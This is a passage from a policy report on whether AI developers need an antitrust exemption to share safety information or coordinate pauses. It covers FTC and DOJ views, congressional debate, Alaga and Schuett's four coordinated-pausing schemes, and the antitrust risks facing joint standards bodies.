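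FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized the idea, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies wanted barriers to keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. But he runs one of the two agencies that would decide whether to sue, so companies have to take his opinion seriously.

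The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he would consider "creative solutions" while watching for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was in charge of antitrust, and Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that he was weighing whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He promised a meeting to any leading developer that asked for one, but said on 17 September that none had.

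Congress has been divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in that year's negotiations. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

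### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limited what they shared with each other about Chinese copying of their models because they weren't sure what the law allowed. Guidance from the agencies would reassure them about government lawsuits, but subscribers or competitors could still sue. Only a statute could reliably prevent that. Congress passed an antitrust exemption in 2015 for companies that exchange cyber-threat information for security purposes.

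Opponents answer that lawful safety work doesn't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins likewise thinks the debate understates what companies can already do. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

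For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, companies would soon offer other social benefits as reasons too. The Chamber published no count of the answers, so the answers are useful mainly for the arguments they contain.

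Several of the experts also doubted that Congress would write a good exemption. A statute could quickly become obsolete as AI changes, whereas an agency can revise or withdraw its guidance. This is a strong argument for using guidance to cover information sharing and common tests, but a weaker one for using it to cover a joint pause, because guidance can't make an illegal agreement legal.

Under Alaga and Schuett's 2023 plan for coordinated pausing, developers would resume work only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The paper describes four versions of the plan and identifies antitrust law as an important obstacle.

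In the first version, pausing is voluntary and developers respond to public pressure. The antitrust risk is low if each company really decides alone, but a rival can keep working while others pause. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause together. This protects a careful company better, but the agreement also gives an antitrust plaintiff the best evidence. In the third, one auditor tests models from several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. The auditor can keep each developer's secrets from the others, but the developers' promise to pause is still an agreement about output.

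The fourth version is a law that requires developers to run the tests and pause when a model fails. The companies then don't need an agreement, and the law can also cover developers that would never have joined one. But legislators may be slow or choose the wrong tests, and American law can't easily stop work in China. If society wants a joint pause, this version is still better than a broad antitrust exemption, which would let the companies decide when to stop competing and for how long. Congress could also exempt individual pauses that a public authority had approved for a fixed period, which would be faster than passing a new law each time.

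### Open bodies and closed groups

An open body such as Partnership on AI carries less antitrust risk than a group of rivals, partly because its members include newspapers, universities and civil society groups. These members don't profit when AI companies compete less, and some would probably object if a working group started to discuss launch dates. Partnership on AI's guidance is also voluntary, so each provider still makes its own release decisions.

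Making an anticompetitive agreement in public doesn't make it legal, and two companies could still make a secret deal after a public workshop. The engineers' association was a respectable professional body, yet its rule was illegal. An open body is safer if it publishes evidence, tests and advice, and lets each developer decide separately what to do with them.

To limit its antitrust risk, a joint body gives up much of what could change a release decision. It can't safely organise a common launch date or punish a member that releases early. Partnership on AI had other reasons to keep its guidance voluntary, including its need for consensus, but a compulsory rule would also have brought legal risk.

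The three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could agree on more, but an excluded developer such as Cohere could sue if customers began to insist on the authority's approval. The founders could reduce that risk by letting other developers join, giving them a right of appeal and hiring independent staff to run the tests. But those procedures would not remove the central antitrust problem if the authority also set a joint limit on the pace of development.

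Government supervision could provide more protection. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit against investment banks over how they had sold new shares, because the Securities and Exchange Commission already regulated that conduct and the suit could have conflicted with its rules. A purely private AI authority couldn't use this defence, so its founders would have to justify its rules under ordinary antitrust law.
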